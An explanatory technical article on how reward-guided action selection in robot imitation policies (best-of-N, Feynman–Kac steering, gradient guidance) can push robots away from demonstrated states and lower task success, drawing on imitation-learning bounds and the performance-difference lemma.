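# How reward-guided robot actions compound into drift away from the demonstrations

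## What does it mean to guide a robot's actions with a reward?

Robots that handle objects increasingly run on policies learned from human demonstrations. A policy is a rule, in practice a neural network, that turns the robot's observations into its next motor commands. A person repeatedly steers the robot arm through a task by remote control while software records the camera images and the matching commands. For example, *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 100 such demonstrations, recorded at ten samples a second, to train its policies. Training adjusts the network until it reproduces the recorded commands when given the recorded images. This is imitation learning, and the resulting network is the base policy.

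Guiding the base policy with a reward means changing its output while leaving the network frozen. At run time, separate software called the scorer rates actions the network could produce, and the robot carries out actions that rate well. The scorer may be a hand-written reward function, a physics simulator, a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text), or a critic (a network that predicts how much reward will follow an action). Engineers guide policies this way mostly to save money, because collecting more demonstrations takes human hours and retraining a large network takes a lot of computation.

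*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated task in which a robot arm has to put a red apple on a plate.

### From noise to an action chunk

Demonstrations of the same task usually differ. One person reaches for the apple from the left and another from the right, and a network that gives only the best-fitting command would tend to average the two and drive the gripper into the apple. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in a pushing task where the arm can go round a T-shaped block on either side. Its network learns the distribution of demonstrated motions and draws one sample from it, so the arm keeps to one side in any one run.

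The sampling works by removing noise. During training, software adds random noise to a recorded sequence of actions, and the network learns to predict that noise from the corrupted sequence and the camera images. At run time, the sequence starts as pure noise. In each round, the network predicts the noise and the software subtracts some of it, until a clean sequence of actions remains. Ten rounds took a tenth of a second on Chi and colleagues' real robot.

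Flow matching is a close relative. Take a demonstrated sequence A and a sequence of random noise ε, and draw the straight line between them:

A_τ = (1 − τ) ε + τ A, with τ running from 0 to 1.

A point that travels along this line has the constant velocity A − ε. The network learns to predict this velocity from only the blurred point A_τ, the value of τ and the robot's observation. To produce an action, the software draws fresh noise and takes a few steps along the predicted velocities. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) used ten steps, with a network that takes in two or three camera images, a written instruction and the arm's joint angles. Such a network is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a more recent VLA that needs four steps.

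The policy outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of motions. A chunk has 50 motions in π0 and 16 in the policies of Xu and colleagues. The robot need not carry out the whole chunk. Xu and colleagues' robot executed eight of the 16 motions, then took new images and generated a new chunk. Executing more of each chunk makes the motion smoother and more consistent, while executing less lets the robot react sooner when something slips. Each query of the policy is one decision. In the apple task, the robot executes five control steps per decision and an episode lasts at most 200 control steps, which allows up to 40 decisions. Every chunk moves the arm, and perhaps the apple, so every decision changes the images that the next one depends on. Engineers call this a closed loop, and errors can build up in it.

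### Proxy score and episode success

In Khattar and colleagues' method, the policy (π0.5, a successor to π0) generates N candidate chunks from the same images at each decision, and a physics simulator plays each one forward for five control steps. A task score rewards progress toward the first goal condition the robot has not yet met. For the apple, that means moving the gripper toward it and grasping it, then lifting it and carrying it toward the plate. The simulator's own reward and a bonus for finishing the task are added to this score. A safety score deducts points for each predicted violation, such as touching an obstacle. Each score counts for half of the total.

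The resulting number is a proxy score for episode success, which here means that the apple is on the plate at the end of the run. The proxy score may not match episode success, for two reasons. First, the simulator may predict the motion wrongly. Khattar and colleagues introduce such errors on purpose, for instance by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted object positions, and then score the selected chunk again in an undisturbed simulator. They call this second number the clean score. Second, both scores cover only the next five steps. A chunk that rushes the gripper to the apple can score high, even in a simulator with perfect physics, if the resulting grip fails only later, during the lift.

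Published success rates can overstate how often a robot finishes its task. In its real-robot trials, *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counted grasping the right object as 50% success and finishing the task as 100%. A robot that always grasped the right object but never finished the task would score 50%.

### The target most guidance aims at

Picking whatever scores highest would throw away what the demonstrations taught. Most methods therefore aim, at least on paper, at a compromise:

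q(a | s) = p(a | s) · exp( r(s, a) / α ) / Z(s)

Here p(a | s) is the probability that the base policy gives to chunk a in state s, r(s, a) is the proxy score, α is a positive number called the temperature, and Z(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call q an exponentially tilted distribution.

The formula is the exact answer to a natural question. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, state it as the distribution that maximises the expected score minus α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The proof takes a line. For any candidate distribution m, writing out the definitions gives

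E_m[r] − α KL(m ‖ p) = α log Z − α KL(m ‖ q).

The first term on the right does not depend on m, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when m equals q, so q is the best choice. *QPILOTS* (2026) derives the same form for robot policies by capping the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. In *BayesFP*, Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos (2026) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the demonstrations as the prior and the score as the evidence.

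A made-up example shows the effect of the temperature α. Suppose the base policy reaches for the apple from above 90% of the time and from the side 10% of the time, and the scorer gives these approaches 0.2 and 0.5. The side approach's share rises from 10% to 23% at α = 0.3, 69% at α = 0.1, and 98% at α = 0.05. Suppose there is also a third chunk, a wild swipe that the base policy would produce once in a million draws and that the scorer wrongly rates at 1.0. The swipe's share is about 0.1% at α = 0.1, 18% at α = 0.05, and 73% at α = 0.04. Only a chunk with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero at every temperature.

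Guidance strength is a general term for how much a method favours the score over the base policy. Some papers divide the score by a temperature, and others multiply it by a weight, usually written λ or β, so stronger guidance means a lower temperature or a higher weight.

### Three ways to approach the target

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Guide Your Flow* that the tilted distribution is easy to write down but hard to sample from. The network can sample from p, but nobody can list all the chunks and reweight them.

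Best-of-N is the crudest way around this. Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, sample five chunks at each decision, score them all, execute the best one and repeat. Their method has no temperature, so N controls how strongly the scores affect the robot's actions. With N = 1 the robot runs the base policy, and a larger N gives the scorer more chunks to choose from. Khattar and colleagues also test a soft version, which draws one of the N candidates at random with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled score. With enough candidates, this draw approximates the tilted distribution. In both versions, the robot executes only chunks that the base policy generated.

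The drawback is that if good chunks are rare, nearly all the computation goes into finished candidates that the software then discards. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) develops Feynman–Kac steering for image and text models, which removes poor candidates earlier. It runs a population of samples, called particles, through the noise-removal steps together. At intervals the software estimates what each half-finished particle will turn into, scores the estimate, and draws a new population in which promising particles appear several times and poor ones disappear. The weights at these rounds must multiply to exp(λ · r) for the finished sample, so that the whole procedure targets the tilted distribution. This method can produce samples that the base model rarely generates. With eight particles, it raised the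 share of toxic passages from a text model from 0.3% to 64.7%.

In robot policies based on flow matching, the flow is deterministic, so two copies of the same particle would follow the same path to the same chunk. To let the copies diverge, Sirigiri and colleagues replace the flow with a random process that has the same distribution at every stage.

Gradient guidance does without a population. At each generation step the software asks in which direction a small change to the unfinished chunk would raise the score, and adds a push in that direction:

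new velocity = predicted velocity + λ · (gradient of the score)

*VG-Steer* (2026) observes that recent robot methods use this same mechanism and differ mainly in the score that guides it. Guidance can produce actions that plain sampling would be unlikely to find however many samples were drawn, which makes the method both appealing and risky.

Guidance is also a rough approximation. The exact correction requires an average over all the finished chunks that an unfinished one could still become. Common methods replace that average with a single guess at the finished chunk, and Huang and colleagues point out that the resulting distribution is poorly understood. They work out one case in full, with a bell-shaped base distribution and a quadratic reward. For a base variance of 1 and λ = 1, exact tilting reduces the variance to 0.33, while greedy guidance, an idealised form of the usual gradient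 methods, reduces it to about 0.002. The same λ can therefore produce a mild preference in one method and near-total collapse onto one action in another, so a λ from one paper does not carry over to the next.

Some systems combine the families. Liu and colleagues apply gradient pushes and Feynman–Kac resampling to the same batch of chunks. When they removed the gradient, success fell close to zero in all the simulated tasks in that comparison, whereas removing the resampling lowered success less and somewhat reduced efficiency and stability. The comparison covers one system and one kind of reward, with 50 episodes per task.

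### When the score has no gradient

Best-of-N works with any scorer that returns a number. Feynman–Kac steering also works without derivatives, but it needs a usable score for half-finished chunks, and if the scorer is a simulator, it would have to run again for every particle at every round. Gradient guidance needs a score that changes smoothly with the action and that the software can differentiate.

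Many natural scorers fail that requirement. A success test returns 1 if the apple is on the plate and 0 otherwise, so almost any small change to the motion leaves the score unchanged and gives no direction for improving it. Khattar and colleagues' safety check counts violations in a simulator, so its score changes only in whole steps. A vision-language model that answers "yes" or "no" to a picture of the scene has the same problem.

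One remedy is to train a smooth critic to predict the outcome and then differentiate the critic, but this introduces the critic's own errors. Liu and colleagues instead have a vision-language model write a short program that computes a reward from distances and angles between points on the objects and the proposed path. The gradient passes through the program but not the model. *JevVLA* (2026) mentions another option, path-integral methods, which improve an action by comparing the scores of many sampled variations.

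### Unlikely actions and unfamiliar states

The demonstrations define a distribution over pairs of states and actions, and it splits into two factors:

d(s, a) = d(s) · d(a | s)

The factor d(s) describes where the demonstrators' robot spent its time, and d(a | s) describes what they did there. Action support, which concerns d(a | s), is the set of actions that have positive probability in a given state, under the demonstrators or the base policy that imitates them. State drift, which concerns d(s), occurs when the robot visits states that are rare or absent in the recordings. A support constraint is any rule that keeps the chosen actions, or the visited states, within what the data covers.

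If the gripper hovers right above the apple, as it did in many demonstrations, and then sweeps sideways, it takes an unusual action in a familiar state. This can be detected from the low probability the base policy gives that action. But suppose the apple rolls against the edge of the table, where no demonstrator ever had to pick it up, and the gripper descends and closes as usual. The state is now unfamiliar, yet the base policy may still give this ordinary action a high probability, because the network has to spread a total probability of one over some set of actions whatever images it receives. A high p(a | s) is therefore no evidence that s resembles anything in the training data.

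The tilted formula contains p(a | s) and the score but no term for d(s). A method that samples from it perfectly keeps each chunk near the base policy's usual actions but does not directly limit where a series of chunks takes the arm.

Drift can also start without a reward. Xu and colleagues trained a robot to hand tools to a person. Some recorded chunks began while the robot was waiting and continued into the handover, so the trained policy sometimes started moving when it should have stayed still. These false starts moved the arm into positions outside the training data, and eventually the robot offered a tool before the person had reached for one. Xu and colleagues reduced the false starts with a form of run-time steering. A fair test of whether guidance causes drift therefore needs to compare the guided policy with the same policy unguided.

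## How does one high-scoring action make later actions worse?

Suppose the demonstrators in the apple task always raised the gripper above the apple, slowed down and then descended. Suppose also that the scorer rewards only how close the gripper gets to the apple in the next five control steps. The base policy proposes five chunks. Four follow the demonstrators' arc, and one cuts the corner slightly. The robot executes that one because it brings the gripper closest to the apple. The chunk is a normal output of the base policy, and its only effect so far is to leave the gripper a centimetre lower than it was at this stage in most recordings.

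The next camera images show this lower gripper. The recordings contain fewer images like these for the network to learn from, so more of its candidates are poor. If the share of good candidates falls from 80% to 30%, the chance that five draws include at least one good candidate falls from more than 99.9% to 83%. If the share falls to 5%, the chance is 23%. Sampling several candidates can therefore hide the decline at first, as long as the scorer picks a good one.

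The scorer may also get worse as the robot drifts. In *ReGuide*, Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues (2026) steer drifting robots back toward demonstrated states with a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts the state a chunk will lead to. They point out that this model extrapolates far from its training data, where its gradients may produce poor actions. A physics simulator does not depend on training data in this way, but if it simulates only five steps ahead, the next shortcut will still score well. The robot then takes that shortcut too and makes its next decision from an even less familiar state.

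### Drift without a scorer

Without the scorer, most of this loop remains, because an unguided policy makes small mistakes of its own. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost, then

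J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T² ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal reason why the loss can grow with the square of T. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the robot never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Multiplying each loss by its probability and summing over t gives an expected loss of at most εT(T + 1)/2.

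With a 1% error rate and the apple task's 40 decisions, the robot would lose 7.2 decisions on average. With 80 decisions it would lose 25.3, about three and a half times as many. If each mistake affected only its own decision, the robot would lose an average of 0.4 decisions out of 40 and 0.8 out of 80.

Quadratic growth is the worst case, although some problems do reach it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also prove a milder bound, in which the extra cost is at most uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the states the policy visits, and u is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the expert took over right afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. If the gripper has knocked the apple off the table, even an expert may be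 unable to finish, and u can be as large as the number of steps left.

### Continuous actions

Both bounds depend on how often the policy's action differs from the expert's. Counting differences works for discrete actions such as chess moves, but motor commands vary continuously, and a network almost never reproduces one exactly. By that count ε is 1, which makes the quadratic bound uninformative.

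In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct a family of control problems in which a learner can match the expert on demonstrated states to within a small error δ. They prove that for any learner that returns a "simple" policy, there is at least one of these problems on which its error when executed over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T · δ, up to a fixed ceiling. A simple policy is smooth, has no memory, and has the same randomness in every state. Below the ceiling, this lower bound doubles about every 14 steps and grows about 130-fold in 100 steps.

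The machines in these problems are stable, which makes the result surprising. If the machine runs with no control input, a small offset dies out, and it also dies out under the expert's control. The growth comes from something the demonstrations leave open. There are two possible machines, and the demonstrations look the same on both because they never contain an offset in one particular direction. The learner still has to choose some response to such an offset. Call the response a, meaning that the policy adds a times the current offset x to the next one. For one choice of the construction's parameter, the next offset is

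(1.2 + a) · x on the first machine, and (a − 0.95) · x on the second.

The two experts use a = −1.2 and a = 0.95, and each value removes the offset in one step on that expert's machine. No single value shrinks the offset on both machines. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes it grow by 7.5% per step on either one. Doing nothing would be safe but would fail to copy the demonstrated motion. On the first machine, copying that motion cancels the coupling that would otherwise damp the offset.

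The result is worse if the machine itself may be unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that error then grows as 2^T, or about a thousandfold in ten steps, again up to a ceiling. This holds for every learner that has only the expert's demonstrations, including those whose policies have memory.

These theorems show that such problems exist, but not how fast a real gripper drifts. The diffusion policies and action chunks used in robotics fall outside the class of simple policies. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a hard but stable system, ordinary imitation accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of actions removed the exponential growth in error. Ordinary imitation also got worse at the task during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell, so a low imitation error is weak evidence that a policy will not drift.

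The theorems hold even for learners that know the cost function, because a cost function does not specify how the machine will respond to an offset absent from the demonstrations. A learner that also knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the machine stable. In principle, an accurate simulator therefore gives a scorer information about the machine's response that a reward function alone cannot.

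### Pushes in the same direction

If an unguided policy goes slightly too far left in one action chunk and slightly too far right in the next, the errors partly cancel. A scorer with a fixed preference pushes successive chunks in the same direction, so their errors cancel much less.

In the apple example, suppose the candidates differ in how much they cut the corner, with a bell-shaped spread of standard deviation σ around the demonstrators' average. A single draw deviates by zero on average, but the largest shortcut among five draws deviates by an average of 1.16σ. With no correction, choosing the largest shortcut 40 times would add up to about 47σ, while 40 single draws would typically end up about 6σ from the average path. Yet each selected chunk is ordinary, because about one draw in eight cuts the corner by at least 1.16σ more than average.

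In *PPGuide*, Wang, Jha and colleagues (2026) designed their guidance to avoid a related problem. They train a classifier to recognise the moments in a run that mattered most for success or failure, such as the final grasp. The classifier's gradient then pulls the policy toward successful patterns and pushes it away from failed ones. They recommend making the pull much weaker than the push, because a strong, constant pull can destabilise the policy by forcing unrelated parts of the motion to resemble, say, a grasp.

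Guidance can push in different directions at different steps. If the scorer's errors are random, the pushes partly cancel, and if its scores start to favor upward motion once the gripper gets too low, guidance corrects the drift. Engineers may also want a steady push, for example toward a faster path that works just as well as the demonstrators' slow one. The quadratic bound does not distinguish these cases, because it counts every disagreement with the expert as a mistake. Guidance raises ε by design, which weakens the guarantee but does not by itself make the robot fail.

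### A toy example with a threshold

An illustration with invented numbers shows when a steady push overwhelms the policy's own corrections. Let x be the offset from the demonstrated path, starting at 0. The demonstrations cover offsets of up to 1 in either direction. Within this band the policy removes 20% of the offset at each step, and outside it the policy corrects nothing. Guidance adds g at every step:

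next x = 0.8x + g, if |x| ≤ 1

next x = x + g, if |x| > 1

| Step | Offset with g = 0.18 | Offset with g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 1.04 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 2.04 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 4.04 |

With the weaker push, the offset settles near 0.9. The stronger push is only 39% larger, but it moves the offset out of the band at step 8, and the offset then grows by the full 0.25 at every step.

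The offset stops growing when the correction equals the push, which happens when 0.2x = g, or x = 5g. This resting point lies within the band only if 5g ≤ 1, so the threshold is g = 0.2.

The threshold exists because the example limits how strongly the policy can correct. The correction peaks at 0.2 per step, at the edge of the band, so it cannot balance a larger push. If the policy removed 20% of the offset at any distance, the offset would settle at 5g for every g, with no threshold. If the policy corrected by a constant 0.2 outside the band, the threshold would stay at 0.2, but the offset at step 20 would be 1.64 instead of 4.04. A real network's corrections may fade gradually and unevenly, so there is no reason to expect such a sharp threshold on a robot.

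Switching the guidance off may not remove the offset. If the push of 0.25 stops after step 7, the offset is 0.99 and shrinks by a fifth at every step, but if the push stops after step 8, the offset stays at 1.04 indefinitely.

Guidance below the threshold also reduces the error the robot can tolerate. At g = 0.18, the offset rests at 0.9, so any chance error larger than 0.1 in the same direction pushes it out of the band. The unguided policy rests at 0 and could tolerate an error of up to 1. A guided robot can therefore look steady in most runs even though a much smaller error would push it out of the band.

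### When drift dies out

Drift stays bounded if the policy and the robot together shrink disturbances. Suppose the effect of any disturbance after k steps is at most Cρᵏ times its original size, where C is a constant and ρ < 1. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error during execution is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the imitation error, where L measures how sharply the policy's actions change with the state. This factor does not depend on the length of the task. In the toy example, ρ is 0.8 inside the band, so 1/(1 − ρ) is 5, the same multiplier as in the resting point 5g.

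Some of the shrinking can come from the hardware. A funnel-shaped socket centres a peg that enters slightly off, whatever the policy does. Software below the policy can help too. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, point out that many robot policies output target positions for the gripper, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm toward each one. Two arms that start slightly apart and receive the same targets will therefore converge. But if guidance shifts every target toward the table, the controller will move the arm there. Accurate tracking also won't bring back the apple once it has rolled away.

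Demonstrations can also teach the policy to correct its errors, but an expert who never strays provides no examples of how to return. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the commands the robot executes while recording the clean commands the expert intended, so that the data show how the expert responds to small offsets. They keep some demonstrations free of noise because noise shifts the path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs would learn the shifted path. Their analysis covers machines that are unstable on their own, as long as the expert keeps them stable and the motion is smooth. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, adding enough noise improved performance about as much as more elaborate methods that query the expert repeatedly.

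In the toy example, this kind of data would widen the band. If the policy removed 20% of any offset up to 2, the threshold would double to 0.4. But small random noise only covers the area near the demonstrated path, and a persistent push could still carry the robot beyond it.

In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) had a person watch the robot, take over when it was heading for trouble, and steer it back. They added only the correction and the moments just before it to the training data. In one task, the robot had to put a pen in a box. A policy trained on 40 full demonstrations succeeded in 60% of trials with a camera on the arm and 40% with a camera facing the scene. With 20 full demonstrations and 20 corrections, it succeeded in 100% and 90%, respectively. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the exact size of the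 improvement is uncertain, but corrections also beat the same number of extra full demonstrations in the two other tasks, scooping rice and folding trousers. None of these policies used reward guidance, so the experiment does not show how well such corrections work when guidance keeps pushing the robot away from the demonstrations.

Some tasks tolerate an offset. A robot can place an apple two centimetres from the centre of a plate and still succeed, but it fails if it misses the hole by two centimetres when inserting a peg. Short tasks also leave less time for drift to build up. Even at g = 0.25, a seven-step toy task ends before the offset leaves the band.

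### How often the robot looks again

Replanning more often lets the robot react sooner, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it can also increase error. They assume that the machine is stable when it plays out a fixed sequence of commands. Even then, an imperfect policy that responds at every step can amplify an offset, as with the two machines described earlier. If the robot instead executes a long enough chunk before replanning, the offset has time to shrink because the machine is stable. The error over the whole run is then at most a constant times the imitation error, and that constant does not grow with T.

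The benefit comes from executing the chunk, so a policy that predicts many steps but replans after each one gets no such guarantee. The chunks need not be long, and the theory predicts little further gain beyond a certain length. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of tool hanging, a difficult simulated task, and varied how much of each chunk the robot executed. Executing slightly longer chunks raised success sharply.

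*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) explains the gain differently, as the result of keeping unfamiliar images out of the network for a while. Near the end of a chunk, the robot acts on images from several steps ago, when it had accumulated less error and was closer to the demonstrated states. If the network can predict well enough what the expert would do a few steps later, an action based on that older, more familiar image can be more accurate than one based on the latest image.

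The stability assumption may often fail. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small action errors in twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether they grew or shrank, both when the robot played out the rest of the chunk and when it replanned after the error. Few states could be confidently classified as stable, and errors commonly grew in the states where the trend could be determined. Replanning rarely made growing errors clearly shrink.

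An injected error resembles a single guidance push, so these results suggest that neither the robot's passive motion nor the base policy reliably absorbs such a push. But the errors in this experiment were small and did not come from a scorer. The results also show how deviations spread, not whether the task fails.

With guidance, chunk length also changes how often the scorer selects actions. If the robot in the apple task executed 50 control steps per decision instead of five, the scorer would make at most four selections per episode instead of 40. Whether fewer selections mean less drift depends on how long the effect of each selection lasts.

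The toy example can show both possibilities. Let the robot execute k steps per decision. At the start of each chunk, the policy plans its usual 20% corrections for the offset it starts from, and these planned corrections take no account of the pushes that follow. If guidance adds g at every step, the offset after the chunk is

0.8^k · x + k · g

and the threshold for g falls from 0.2 at k = 1 to about 0.15 at k = 4 and 0.10 at k = 8. Longer chunks are worse here, because pushes pile up before the policy can respond. If guidance instead adds one push per decision, however long the chunk is, the threshold for that push rises from 0.2 to 0.59 and 0.83, because the policy completes more of its correction between pushes. A chunk that starts with one small shortcut and then follows the demonstrated path is close to the second case, while a chunk that keeps descending too fast for its whole length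 is close to the first.

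## Why can better scores at every step lower episode success?

Engineers can easily test a scorer on states from recorded runs of the base policy. At each recorded decision, the scorer picks among new candidate actions, and engineers check whether its picks beat the policy's usual choice. A scorer can do well on this test even if the robot it guides finishes fewer tasks than it would under the base policy alone. The performance-difference lemma, a formula from reinforcement learning, shows where the loss comes from.

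### The performance-difference lemma

Let V_t(s) be the probability that the robot finishes the task if it is in state s at decision t and the base policy makes all the remaining decisions. Let Q_t(s, a) be the same probability if the robot first executes chunk a and the base policy then takes over. Q is the base policy's action-value. The difference is the advantage of the chunk:

A_t(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)

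The base policy's own chunks have an average advantage of zero, because V is the average of Q over those chunks.

Now follow a guided run of T decisions through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_T. At the end, V_T(s_T) is 1 if the apple is on the plate and 0 if it is not. This outcome equals the starting value plus all the changes along the way:

V_T(s_T) = V_0(s_0) + Σ [ V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − V_t(s_t) ], summed from t = 0 to T − 1

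The values in between cancel. After the robot executes chunk a_t, the average of V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) is Q_t(s_t, a_t), so each bracket is on average the advantage of that chunk. Averaging over guided runs gives

success(guided) − success(base) = Σ E_guided[ A_t(s_t, a_t) ]

Kakade and Langford proved this in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) for tasks without a fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* leaves the version with a fixed number of steps as an exercise.

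The sum uses the base policy's advantages at the states the guided policy visits. A test on recorded runs uses the base policy's states instead, so it computes a different sum even when every advantage is exact.

Suppose a task has two decisions, reaching and descending. The base policy usually reaches in an arc but takes a shortcut 10% of the time. It finishes the task 80% of the time after either reach, so the shortcut has an advantage of zero. Guidance always picks the shortcut, and then a fast descent. After an arc, a fast descent succeeds 90% of the time, an advantage of 10 points. After a shortcut, which leaves the gripper lower, it succeeds 50% of the time, an advantage of −30 points. In the recorded runs, 90% of descents follow an arc, so the offline check predicts a gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 points. But the guided robot always descends after a shortcut, so its success rate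 falls from 80% to 50%.

Kakade and Langford also studied a cautious mixture, which follows the new policy with probability m at each decision and the old one otherwise. In the two-decision task, this mixture changes success by 6m − 36m² points, where 6m is the gain predicted offline and 36m² is the loss from the change in states. Success peaks at m = 1/12, a quarter of a point above the base policy's, and falls below the base policy's when m exceeds 1/6. Kakade and Langford prove that, in general, the predicted gain grows in proportion to m, while the penalty for changed states grows at most in proportion to m².

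### How wrong can the offline check be?

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman et al., 2015) extended this result from mixtures to any pair of policies. In a given state, the total variation distance between the guided and base policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of chunks. Let D be this distance in the state where it is largest, and let M be the largest absolute value of the advantage.

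Their proof runs both policies with matched random numbers, so that in any shared state they pick the same chunk with probability at least 1 − D. Until the policies first disagree, both robots are in the same state and the offline check makes no error. By decision t, they have disagreed at least once with probability at most 1 − (1 − D)^t. After a disagreement, the guided policy's average advantage can differ between the two robots' states by at most 4DM. Adding this up over T decisions gives

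error of the offline check ≤ 4DM · Σ [1 − (1 − D)^t] ≤ 2MD² · T(T − 1)

Schulman and colleagues give the bound for tasks without a fixed end as 4MγD²/(1 − γ)². The discount factor γ reduces the weight of rewards at each further step, and 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the task's length.

With D = 1%, M = 1 and 40 decisions, the middle expression is 28 percentage points. Best-of-N departs much further from the base policy. If no two candidates tie, best-of-2 has D = 25% in every state, whatever the scorer, and best-of-5 has D = 53%. For best-of-2 over 40 decisions, the bound is 36M. Success can't change by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if M is below about 1/36. Even if no chunk could change the chance of success by more than one point, the offline check could still be wrong by up to 36 points. A good offline result therefore gives little assurance, though the bound doesn't show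 that best-of-2 does harm.

Schulman and colleagues had this problem too. The penalty their theory recommends would have made each training update very small, so they instead limited the average KL divergence over the states the old policy visited. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later supported this choice with a bound that uses the average divergence rather than the largest. The average is easier to check on a robot because engineers can estimate it from runs of the base policy.

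### When the score is the exact action-value

Drift alone cannot explain the loss. Suppose the scorer returned the exact value of Q_t(s, a) in every state the robot reached. The best of N candidates is at least as good as their average, and their average advantage is zero in expectation. Every term in the lemma would then be zero or positive, so guidance could not lower the expected success rate, however far the robot drifted.

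This works because the exact action-value already accounts for the harm drift causes. If a shortcut leads to a position from which the base policy fumbles the grasp, the shortcut has a low Q and the scorer rejects it. If the robot ends up in a strange state anyway, the scorer compares the chunks available there, and picking the better ones still helps. The tilted distribution from the first section has the same guarantee, since it moves probability toward chunks with higher Q. Gradient guidance has it only if its pushes raise Q on average, and a large push can overshoot.

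The guarantee applies to the average over many runs and does not specify how large the gain will be. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an example with two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A policy that picks each half the time succeeds in 50% of runs. Reweighting the actions by their exact success rates raises this to 50.005%, and always choosing the better action would raise it only to 50.5%.

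Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, estimated action-values in simulation for policies that also predict the camera images resulting from an action. They ran each candidate chunk several times from the same saved state, letting the policy finish the task each time. Choosing among 16 ordinary samples by the outcome of a single run seemed to raise success from 46.1% to 58.3%, but most of this gain came from luck in the later decisions. When they chose by three runs per candidate and scored the choice on a fresh run, about 9% of the apparent gain remained. A single simulated run is therefore a poor estimate of action-value, even in a perfect simulator.

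They then trained a selector on such outcomes. It replaces the policy's chunk with a shifted version only when it predicts that the original will fail. In an offline test on states from the base policy's runs, it added 2.0 points of success per decision, which would suggest a gain of about 6 points over an episode with three such decisions. In closed loop, success rose by 4.7 points, from 76.9% to 81.6%. The shortfall may be chance, since the two tests used different episodes and their uncertainty ranges overlap. The result shows that guidance can raise episode success if the scores are close enough to the right quantity.

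### A score that covers only a few steps

If guidance lowers expected success, then, the chunks it selects must have a negative average advantage in at least some of the states it reaches. One common cause is a short look-ahead. For a task with rewards along the way, the action-value has two parts:

Q(s, a) = expected reward over the next h steps + expected value of the state after those steps

A short-range score, such as Khattar and colleagues' five-step score, includes only the first part. Zhang and Shah rate each chunk by how closely its motion follows a proposed path in the camera image. A chunk can follow the path well and still leave the gripper badly placed for the next chunk.

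In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) isolated this fault with a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. At every step, their planner tried 256 variations of an imitation policy's plan, simulated each for 20 steps and executed the first action of a weighted average. The simulator and the reward were both exact, but a stronger preference for high scores still lowered the robot's total reward from 575 to 396. The imitation policy alone earned 502. When the preference for high scores was strong, the robot fell over in most runs, too late for a 20-step simulation to include the fall.

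The same exact, short-range score worked well in HalfCheetah, where total reward rose from 884 to 980, compared with 412 for the imitation policy alone. A HalfCheetah episode continues after a stumble, but a fall in Hopper ends the episode and loses all later reward. A short look-ahead does the most harm when an action can end the task after the last simulated step.

Adding an estimate of the final state's value would supply the missing part, if the estimate is accurate for the policy that acts next.

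### A score that assumes an expert will continue

A critic that learns only from successful demonstrations estimates how well an expert would do from a given state. The robot's base policy is less skilled, so the best action for an expert may be a bad one for the robot.

Suppose the gripper can pinch the apple near its edge or grasp it from above. After a pinch, an expert would finish the task 95% of the time and the base policy 50%. After a grasp from above, the expert would finish 90% of the time and the base policy 80%. A critic that perfectly predicts the expert's success rate scores the pinch higher, and choosing it lowers the robot's chance of success from 80% to 50%. Guidance at later steps can raise that chance only if the base policy proposes the expert's follow-up. If each candidate has a 1% chance of being that follow-up, a set of five includes it about 5% of the time.

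The u in Ross and colleagues' milder imitation bound also assumes that an expert takes over, which never happens in a guided run.

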